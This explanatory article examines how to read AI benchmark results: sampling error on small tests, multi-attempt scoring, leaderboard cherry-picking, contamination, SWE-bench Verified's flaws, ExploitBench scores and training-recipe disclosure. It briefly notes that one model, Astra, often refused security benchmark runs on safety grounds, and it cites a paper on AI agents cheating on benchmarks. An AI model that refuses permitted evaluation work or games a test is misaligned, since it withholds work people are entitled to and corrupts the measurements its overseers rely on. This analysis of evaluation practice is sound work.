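Under the same conditions, Sol's lead over Opus 5 falls from 43 points to 19. Astra still leads Opus 5 by a wide margin, but its 82.3% is based on only 181 of its 262 runs, because Spence and colleagues counted only runs that produced something to grade and Astra often refused on safety grounds. None of the 181 involved the game programs, on which Sol did especially poorly. If the ungraded runs counted as failures, Astra would have solved 149 of 262, or 57%.

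Scores in other rows come from other sources. The OSWorld team reproduced the Claude score on its benchmark. The Claude scores on BenchCAD reflect three modifications to the test that Anthropic describes in its system card. OpenAI does not say whether Astra's 95.9% reflects the same modifications.

Thirteen rows have no score for any other company's model. OpenAI explains three of these gaps: it says the Claude Fable models refuse most of the questions in those science benchmarks. It doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 is missing from the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. The Next Web reports that Fable 5.1 scored 70 on that index, ahead of Astra's 67, though that result may have come out after OpenAI compiled the table. OpenAI did include five rows in which another company's model beats Astra. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra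 57.2%.

### One problem out of 41

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small test, though scores reported to a tenth of a percent make it look precise. It has 43 problems, two of them public, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark. Epoch AI normally reports results on only the 41 private problems.

The scores in the launch table are consistent with a total of 41 problems. Astra's 97.6% is 40 problems out of 41, and Claude Opus 5's 73.2% is 30. OpenAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.8% in one version of the post and 90.2% in another, which is a difference of one problem (36 versus 37).

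The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the model faced a different set of equally hard problems. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* problems, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 37 out of 41, this gives √(0.902 × 0.098 / 41) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. For 36 out of 41, it gives 5.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 6.9 points. The gap between 90.2% and 87.8% is 2.4 points, far too small to show that one model is better.

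This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty if both models were tested on the same problems, because some of the luck affects both scores equally. Problem-by-problem results would allow a more precise comparison, but the launch table doesn't include them.

Large gaps between scores can still be informative with only 41 problems. Astra leads Opus 5 by 24.4 points, more than three times the standard error of that difference, so luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. Its 9.8-point lead over a model that scored 87.8% is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The standard error formula also becomes unreliable for scores near 100%. For 41 out of 41, it gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model could never fail a problem of this kind.

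A precise score requires many problems, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. At a score of about 90%, Epoch AI would need roughly 900 problems to bring the standard error down to one percentage point. It is hard to produce that many problems when each takes an expert hours or days to solve.

The same model can also solve different problems each time it takes a test. In an earlier test, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same. The problems change as well. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so scores from before then come from a different version of the test.

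### What four attempts can reveal

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving each task, every task is equally hard for it, and its attempts are independent. It fails a given task *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench in one attempt. The formula predicts 1 − 0.441⁴ = 0.962, or about 96%, within four attempts, but the reported figure is 68.7%.

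The formula wrongly assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. If a model always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, it scores 50% with either one attempt or four, but the formula predicts 94% for four. Extra attempts help only with tasks that a model solves sometimes but not always.

Sol comes fairly close to that pattern. Spence and colleagues give its results by type of program and programming language, and combining the languages produces this breakdown:

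| Type of program | Instances | One attempt | Four attempts, predicted | Four attempts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 64 | 94.1% | about 100% | 100% |
| File formats | 64 | 93.8% | about 100% | 100% |
| Firmware | 6 | 83.3% | 99.9% | 83.3% |
| Malware | 64 | 20.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Games | 64 | 12.5% | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| All | 262 | 55.8% | 96.2% | 68.7% |

Sol solved every protocol and file-format instance at least once, but only 16 of the 64 games. The prediction is too high even within the malware and game groups, so difficulty must vary inside them too. Sol never fully solved 82 of the 262 instances. The 55.8% average doesn't show this division between programs that Sol solves reliably and programs that it mostly can't solve.

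The benchmark also contains less independent evidence than its 262 instances suggest. If the instances were unrelated tasks, the standard error of Sol's score would be about 3 points. But they are versions of only 19 programs, and a model that understands one version of a game is more likely to succeed on another. If Sol always succeeded on either every version of a program or none, the standard error would be about 11 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two figures.

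A high score over several attempts is also useful only if someone can recognize the right answer. Astra solved all but two instances within four attempts, but for 69 of them some of its submissions succeeded and others failed. Spence and colleagues used a private grader to identify the successes. An analyst with unknown malware has no such grader, so the single-attempt score of 88.0% is the better guide unless there is another way to check the work.

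### Choosing which result to publish

Even an accurate score can mislead if a company picked it from a larger set of results. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns these votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength.

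In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many unnamed models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the rating they liked best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March.

This practice raises ratings even if none of the variants is better than the others, because each rating contains some random error and the highest of several is likely to be too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the margins of error of about 20 points, so a company with many entries can benefit from chance alone. If 27 identical models had independent errors of this size, and the margins are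 the usual 95% intervals, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

Real variants differ, so the possible gain is larger. Two versions of a bigger model, Aya-Vision-32B, got 1059 and 1097. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Singh and colleagues did not have the ratings of Meta's private variants, so they could not show how much Meta gained. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

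LMArena disputed parts of the paper. It said it was not unfair if one company chose to submit more models than another, and it rejected the proposal to publish ratings of unreleased models because the public could not test them. It was more willing to change how it chose models for comparison.

The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with the high Arena rating was not the one that developers could download. Meta's launch material called it an experimental chat version, but many readers took the rating as that of the public model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Meta admitted to promoting scores from a different version. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, and that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Meta may have been admitting that the versions differed while denying that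 it meant to mislead, but LeCun's remark makes the denial harder to accept.

LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized to please human voters. It then added the public version, which ranked much lower, and said it had updated its policies to prevent such confusion. Readers can check for this by comparing the exact model name on a leaderboard with the name of the model they can use.

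OpenAI's changes to the Astra table raised milder suspicions. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed within hours. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's listed FrontierMath score dropped from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% by the next day, and is 87.8% again in later copies. The test has 41 problems, so the initial drop of almost ten points equals four problems.

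OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few points of noise and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the model version, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. Some edits favoured Anthropic and several were later reversed, so the evidence of deliberate inflation is weak. But OpenAI did not publish a list of what it had changed and why, and Chen would like such lists to become the norm.

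If a few points are noise, as OpenAI says, then several of its leads are too small to show that its model is better. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, for example, Astra scored 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.7%.

### Evaluation Cards

Readers would need fewer of these checks if developers reported test conditions in a standard form. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. Each card shows who reported a score and flags missing settings, thin documentation and disagreements between sources. It also identifies the exact test behind the score. For example, GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on "MATH" is for MATH-500, one benchmark in that family.

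Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the results, grouped by model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 93.9%. Results from agent tests never included the plan or limits of the evaluation. OpenAI gave this kind of detail when it noted that it had removed a six-hour limit on ExploitGym.

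For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures come from databases and leaderboards, and the software may have missed details published in PDFs, so they are better evidence of what readers can easily find than of everything developers have disclosed.

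Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these disagreements are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. On FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, a difference of three problems would exceed it.

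### What a well-documented score supports

Astra's SRE-Bench result is much better documented than most. Readers know the number of instances and attempts, the harness, the effort setting, the grading rule and the absence of safeguards. They can conclude that under those conditions, Astra produced a full solution in 88.0% of its attempts on this set of programs.

Readers cannot conclude why Astra scored as it did. Spence and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary the training, so the result could have many explanations, including a larger model or more practice with compiled code. The score also doesn't establish how Astra would perform in other settings. The test programs average about 17,000 lines, while large commercial systems can have millions, and a customer with the normal safeguards may get a refusal before Astra has analysed anything.

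## Judging whether a model was prepared for the test

The same high score on a benchmark can come from the general ability that the benchmark's designers wanted to measure, from training data that contained the test items, or from training on many tasks of the same kind.

Suppose three models each score 80% on a set of school mathematics problems. The first learned to reason well from a broad range of text, the second was trained on a web page containing the problems and their answers, and the third was trained on 100,000 other problems in the same style. New problems in that style would probably lower the second model's score, and problems in an unfamiliar style might lower the third's. But either drop could also mean that the new problems were harder, so a reader needs to know what was in the training data to tell these explanations apart with any confidence.

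### Copies, paraphrases and practice

If a test asks "A baker sells 12 loaves at $4 each. How much does she earn?" and the same words appear in the training data, the overlap is exact. "At $4 a loaf, what do 12 loaves bring in?" is a paraphrase, and a model that has memorized the answer, $48, can use it for either wording. A problem about a farmer selling 15 baskets at $6 each is practice, because its answer is different and the model has to learn the method to benefit from it.

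Train-test overlap, also called contamination, occurs when a model's training data includes copies or paraphrases of test questions, but the term doesn't cover ordinary practice on similar problems. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that it can arise without any intention to cheat. Crawlers collect benchmarks that researchers have posted online. Some benchmarks reuse public text that developers already train on, such as Wikipedia articles. A company may also store the questions that outsiders send to its model during a test and later train on them.

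*BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on cheating by AI agents, lists training on datasets derived from a benchmark as another route. Such datasets can carry over the content of test items without matching their wording.

GPT-4's training data included the GSM-8K training problems, which are practice problems separate from the test items. It also accidentally included portions of BIG-bench, so it overlapped with that test.

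### Measuring overlap with access to the data

The most common method is n-gram matching, which searches the training data for every run of *n* consecutive words or tokens in a test item. A 20-word question contains eight runs of 13 words. All eight include the tenth word, so changing only that word removes every match. The method therefore easily misses paraphrases, summaries and translations.

Checking for shorter runs of matching text catches more altered copies but also more coincidences. Zhang and colleagues found that test questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, matched a public training dataset on the stock phrase "could be a complete and accurate list of the". Such a match suggests that the data contains LSAT-style questions, but not necessarily the one in the test. Developers also choose whether to allow near matches and how much of an item must match before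 it counts as overlapping. OpenAI compared characters rather than tokens for GPT-4. Overlap percentages from different companies may therefore not be comparable.

Embedding similarity is better at finding paraphrases. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

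cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

A value near 1 means the texts are probably close in meaning. But the farmer problem may also be close to the baker problem, so a high value can't show whether a text is a paraphrase or legitimate practice. Someone has to set a threshold and examine the pairs above it.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check for overlap between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning, and it covers the full task instructions but not the reference answers. Such a check is much easier for 1,535 tasks than for the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, and a clean result for one stage of training does not cover the others. Readers of any overlap figure therefore need to know which stages it includes.

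### Testing from outside

Outsiders usually have only the model and the benchmark. They can look for signs of memorization, or test the model on items it is unlikely to have seen.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Completion test | Give the model the benchmark's name and the start of an item, and see if it reproduces the rest | A developer can train a model not to recite, and a model can benefit from an item it cannot recite |
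| Word probabilities | Look for words that the model finds very improbable, which should be rarer in text it has seen | Depends on assumptions about how often the text appeared in training |
| Order of items | Test whether the model favours the order in which the benchmark lists its items | Can miss items that the model saw separately or in another order |
| Canary string | Put a unique code in the benchmark's files, so that developers can filter them out and outsiders can ask the model for the code | Copies often lack the code, and a model may have learned it from a page that only mentions it |
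| Private test set | Keep some or all items off the internet | The public has to trust the organization that holds them |
| Fresh items | Use material from after the model's training data ends | Later models may train on it, and changing the items makes progress over time harder to follow |

A positive result from a completion test is much more informative than a negative one. A model that recites an obscure item word for word has almost certainly seen the text, but a model that fails to recite it may also have been trained on it. But readers can infer little from one positive result about how much the overlap raised the total score.

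New test problems can give more striking evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. Unless the recent problems were much harder, memorization is the likely explanation.

### How many developers report overlap

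Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes a score on a public benchmark should also publish how much the benchmark overlaps with the training data, or release the data. They examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results from before September 2024, and found enough information about overlap for nine. Four of the nine had open training data that anyone could search. For the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra and Apple Intelligence), the developers published an overlap analysis or described how they filtered out test material.

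Zhang and colleagues contacted developers, which produced new information on three models, though the paper is inconsistent about whether these three are among the nine. Their standard was fairly lenient, because they did not judge the quality of each developer's method.

Later audits gave less credit for disclosing overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies disclosed it adequately, and Islam and Zaman gave no credit for it to any of their 41 entries. The audits used different standards, so these results don't prove that reporting fell from nine to zero. Zhang and colleagues gave OLMo credit for its open data, while Islam and Zaman, who required overlap reporting across all relevant evaluations, gave OLMo 3 none.

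### Training on the test task

Even perfect overlap statistics would not show how much a model had been prepared for a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of using its items. Some developers include question-and-answer data in pre-training. Others, including those of Gemma and Llama 3, chose their data mix partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but think they make comparisons unfair.

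They tested 56 pre-trained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Since newer models often use more compute, they fitted the equation

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is pre-training compute, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c* is the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM-8K.

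Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same practice. For multiple-choice tests, they fine-tuned each one on about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for mathematics on about 600,000 problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the leads almost disappeared:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
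| GSM-8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The last two rows help to rule out memorization. ARC tests school science and HellaSwag tests common sense. In their usual format, the tester compares the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to choose one, the lead rose to more than 11 points on both. The questions were the same, so memorized answers should have helped in both formats. Newer models were apparently just better at multiple choice. On MMLU, which normally lists the options, the lead fell to 0.8 points when they were removed.

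The case is weaker for mathematics. Training on 600,000 problems may teach a model mathematics as well as make it familiar with the test, so equal scores afterwards do not prove that the models were equally able before. The results also come from fairly old models. The method requires fine-tuning each model, so outsiders can't apply it to a model like Astra unless its developer lets them fine-tune it.

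To make the test fairer, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give every model the same practice beforehand. They compare this to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that the result of this approach depends on the practice data, which is a weakness. One model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used to fine-tune it.

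Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with a known answer. They use reinforcement learning to train the model first on that example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it in the second stage for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. To check whether this simply overfit the test, they trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were very close.

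Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by 27 points on average. After the original and these versions all received the method's extra training, the gap almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept an advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That may overstate the effect of familiarity, because their method is itself a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics and could improve the original model's reasoning. It is safer to conclude that a little training can bring the original model up to the level of most of the specialized versions. Customers who use a model as released still benefit from the developer's task-specific training if their work resembles the test.

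### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard programming benchmark in model launches. It has 500 tasks, each built from a real problem report and its fix in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having engineers remove flawed tasks from an earlier set.

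On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 found hard. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those 82 could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that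 knowledge could score at most about 84%, which is close to where progress had slowed.

Some models seemed to have information that the tasks did not give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

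OpenAI then ran a more elaborate completion test. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, official fix and hidden tests, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to elicit anything they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced an official fix or exact details of some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its prompts, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

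This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It is much weaker evidence about their scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized or estimate how many points memorization added. The fixes are also part of popular public software, so a model could have learned them from the projects without training on a copy of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its memory test had found fewer and milder cases. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of faulty tasks. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review in which people made the final judgment found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

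The best model solved about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound even by the lower count of faults, so at least 56 of its successes were on broken tasks. Weak tests that let an incomplete fix pass could explain some of these, but the automated review counted only about 30 tasks with such tests. That leaves at least 26 successes that may have come from good guesses or from memory.

Other testers have also lost confidence in the older benchmark. The research institute Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. A high score from before 2026 is still evidence that a model could fix real software problems, but readers can conclude very little from a difference of a few points near the top.

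### ExploitBench with old and new vulnerabilities

OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6 Astra includes an unusually useful pair of results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into a working attack. The original set has 41 flaws, which *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) dates to 2024 or later. Because Astra's training data might have described them, OpenAI built another set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

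| | Original set | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 41 | 20 |
| Scoring | Partial credit, combined over five attempts | Rate of full success |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

Astra's score fell by 61 points, and contamination may be part of the reason. OpenAI writes in the system card that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the 100%. But the fall doesn't prove that it did, because the two scores measure different things.

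On the original set, a model can earn credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw over five attempts, and one full success in any attempt earns all the credit. Sol's 78.5% therefore includes partial progress, which earns no credit on the new set. Astra's 100% means that it fully succeeded at least once on each of the 41 flaws, though it may have failed in other attempts.

Astra's 39.0% on the new set is probably an average over repeated attempts. It can't be a simple count of flaws, because 39% of 20 is 7.8. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on each attempt at every flaw, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.61⁵). The true figure would be lower if some flaws were much harder than others, but the scoring rule alone could still account for much of the drop.

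The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI warns that some may not permit a full attack under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. If eight of the 20 could not be fully exploited, for example, Astra's 39.0% would equal 65% on the other 12. With only 20 flaws, the standard error is about 11 points, which is too small to explain the whole drop but leaves its exact size uncertain.

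Sol's result also needs correcting for ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose this over a limit on cost or time because prices and server speeds differ between companies for reasons unrelated to ability. But a turn limit penalizes a model that works in many small steps. OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit" and reports 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times the first figure but only about three and a half times the second. The launch table still shows 5.5%, with the correction in a footnote, and OpenAI does not give a score for Astra with the same limits relaxed.

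To find out how much exposure mattered, OpenAI would first have to score both sets by the same rule, with the same number of attempts and the same limits. It would then need to measure how much harder the new set is, which it could do by testing a model of similar ability whose training data ended before the original flaws became public. If that model did equally well on both sets and Astra did much worse on the new one, exposure would be the likely cause. Such a model may not exist, but security experts could attempt both sets instead. The cleanest experiment would train two versions of Astra, with and without material on the original flaws, and compare them on the original set. Only OpenAI could do this, and it would be very expensive.

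The new set is more useful for comparing Astra with Sol because neither model is likely to have memorized flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better on it. Irregular, an outside security company, also reports better results for Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real systems in which nobody had planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither solved any in the top category.

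These results make it unlikely that memorized test items explain Astra's whole lead. The lead could still come from practice rather than general ability, because a model trained on thousands of older flaws would also do better on new ones. To judge that, readers would need to know how much of Astra's training consisted of similar security tasks.

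## Reading a training recipe

OpenAI's documents do not give the number of security tasks used to train Astra, but some developers publish such figures. Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes how the company built 265,617 programming tasks for reinforcement learning.

A full recipe covers the data sources and their proportions, filtering, architecture, training settings, compute and hardware, post-training stages, and the rewards and practice environments. It also covers the experiments behind the developer's choices, including the ones that failed.

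Developers describe these parts at three levels of detail. They may only name a step, as in "we removed duplicates". They may quantify it, for example by reporting that 67% of the documents were exact copies. Or they may publish the software and data, or settings complete enough for someone else to repeat the step.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes fully open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the weights, data, code, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Flash (284 billion). Microsoft AI announced tuning of its weights through outside hosts but keeps the full list of its datasets and data providers private.

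| Part of the recipe | OLMo 3 | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and mixture | Repeatable: data released | Quantified: shares of seven categories | Named, with a total amount |
| Filtering | Repeatable: software released | Partly quantified | Named |
| Architecture | Repeatable | Repeatable from the description | Repeatable |
| Training settings | Repeatable | Quantified | Quantified, with gaps |
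| Compute and hardware | Quantified: chips, days and cost | Quantified: chips for each stage | No credit in the audit described below |
| Post-training stages | Repeatable: data and code released | Quantified | Named, with the main formula |
| Rewards and environments | Repeatable: data and code released | Quantified | Mostly named |
| Ablations and failed attempts | Quantified | Quantified | Partly quantified |

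These labels are rough, because a developer may quantify one step of a part and only name the next.

### Data and filtering

A breakdown of the data shows how much of each kind a model was trained on. In OLMo 3's pre-training mix, 76.1% of the tokens came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from a collection of GitHub code. The base model of MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on 54.6% code and 14.9% general web text. This difference matters when comparing the two models' programming scores.

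Microsoft AI also explains how it set its priorities. It looked for the mix that gave the lowest weighted average of prediction errors on texts it had kept out of training:

0.5 × coding + 0.175 × STEM + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual text.

Coding has half the weight, which helps explain the large share of code. Multilingual text has a twentieth, and the company used only 0.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion tokens it had in its general multilingual category. A customer who needs a model for Polish or Thai learns more from these figures than from a statement that the data was multilingual.

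The report also shows how many times the model trained on each kind of text. On average, it went through the mathematics data 5.28 times but covered only about half of the web text. Models are more likely to memorize repeated text, so an auditor looking for memorized material might start with the mathematics data.

However, categories do not identify sources. A publisher can learn that books and journals supplied 0.9 trillion tokens, but not whether its own books were among them. Anyone can search the data released for OLMo 3, but Ettinger and colleagues describe the released mixes as reconstructions of what they sampled during training, so the files may not match the original run exactly.

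DeepSeek says its training data totals more than 32 trillion tokens and includes mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". It says it prioritized scientific papers and technical reports among the long documents. An engineer can follow that general direction but would have to work out how much of each category to use.

Filtering can shape a model as much as the choice of sources, because developers discard most of what they collect. Ettinger and colleagues report how many web documents remained after each step:

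| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Original collection from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Removing spam, adult sites, non-English pages and low-quality text | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removing repeated passages within and across documents | 9.7 billion |

Less than 4% of the documents remained. A reader can see that the web data is in English by design, and a researcher can run the published filters to find out what else they remove. The institute then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, which let it repeat the better pages and use fewer of the others.

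All three documents contain both exact and vague statements:

| Document | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | "marking any substring of 500 or more bytes that occurred multiple times" | "all crash resumptions and other engineering concerns" |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | "we cap the maximum number of repetitions of any given dataset at 8" | "Jaccard similarity above a given threshold" |
| DeepSeek-V4 | "we clamped the linear component of SwiGLU", to between −10 and 10 | "a more diverse and higher-quality training corpus" |

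The vague phrase about OLMo 3 matters little, because it explains delays within a training time that the team reports anyway. The one about MAI-Thinking-1 matters more. Microsoft AI used Jaccard similarity, the share of short text fragments that two documents have in common, to keep benchmark questions out of its reinforcement learning problems. It doesn't give the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how closely a practice problem could resemble a test question. For pre-training, it does give a threshold of 80% similarity, based on runs of 20 words or tokens.

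DeepSeek uses a vague phrase where a reader would want a breakdown of the data. It is specific about SwiGLU, a calculation inside each layer of the network, and tells engineers exactly how it prevented extreme values there.

### Architecture, settings and hardware

A description of the architecture lets an engineer rebuild the network and estimate how much memory and computation it needs. The architecture description is the strongest part of DeepSeek's report. A language model normally stores information about every earlier token and uses it to process each new one, so long texts take a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly alternates between two kinds of layer that compress this information. One kind merges the information from every 4 tokens into one entry and uses only the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant. The other merges the information from every 128 tokens and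 uses all the entries.

In a million-token text, the first method uses 1,024 of 250,000 entries, and the second uses about 7,800. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that at this length, Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the storage that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed. The report also gives the number of layers (61), their width and the number of experts, and anyone can download the weights and check the design against them.

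Training settings include the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, and the batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. DeepSeek gives both, along with the text lengths it used as training progressed. It also says that Flash trained without the sparse selection of entries for its first trillion tokens, but for Pro it says only that this stage was "a longer stage", so someone trying to repeat the Pro run would have to guess the length.

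The most useful settings are often those reported with a reason or a change of plan. Microsoft AI let the learning rate fall to a tenth of its peak, instead of the more common hundredth, because this gave better results after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues planned the learning rate schedule of their 32-billion-parameter model for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped training at 5.5 trillion, so an engineer who copied only the plan would get a slightly different model.

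Readers can use a recipe's compute and hardware details to budget for a similar project. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training and the stages directly after it took 47 of those days. Post-training took about nine, partly because the team tried several learning rates and lost at least one day of reinforcement learning to instability. A figure for the successful pre-training run alone would leave out these costs. The $2.75 million excludes the cost of the research that produced the recipe, which the team developed mostly on smaller models.

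Microsoft AI used 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips for pre-training and for most of mid-training, then 4,096 for the last stage. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about compute with simple arithmetic if they have enough figures like these.

### Post-training, rewards and environments

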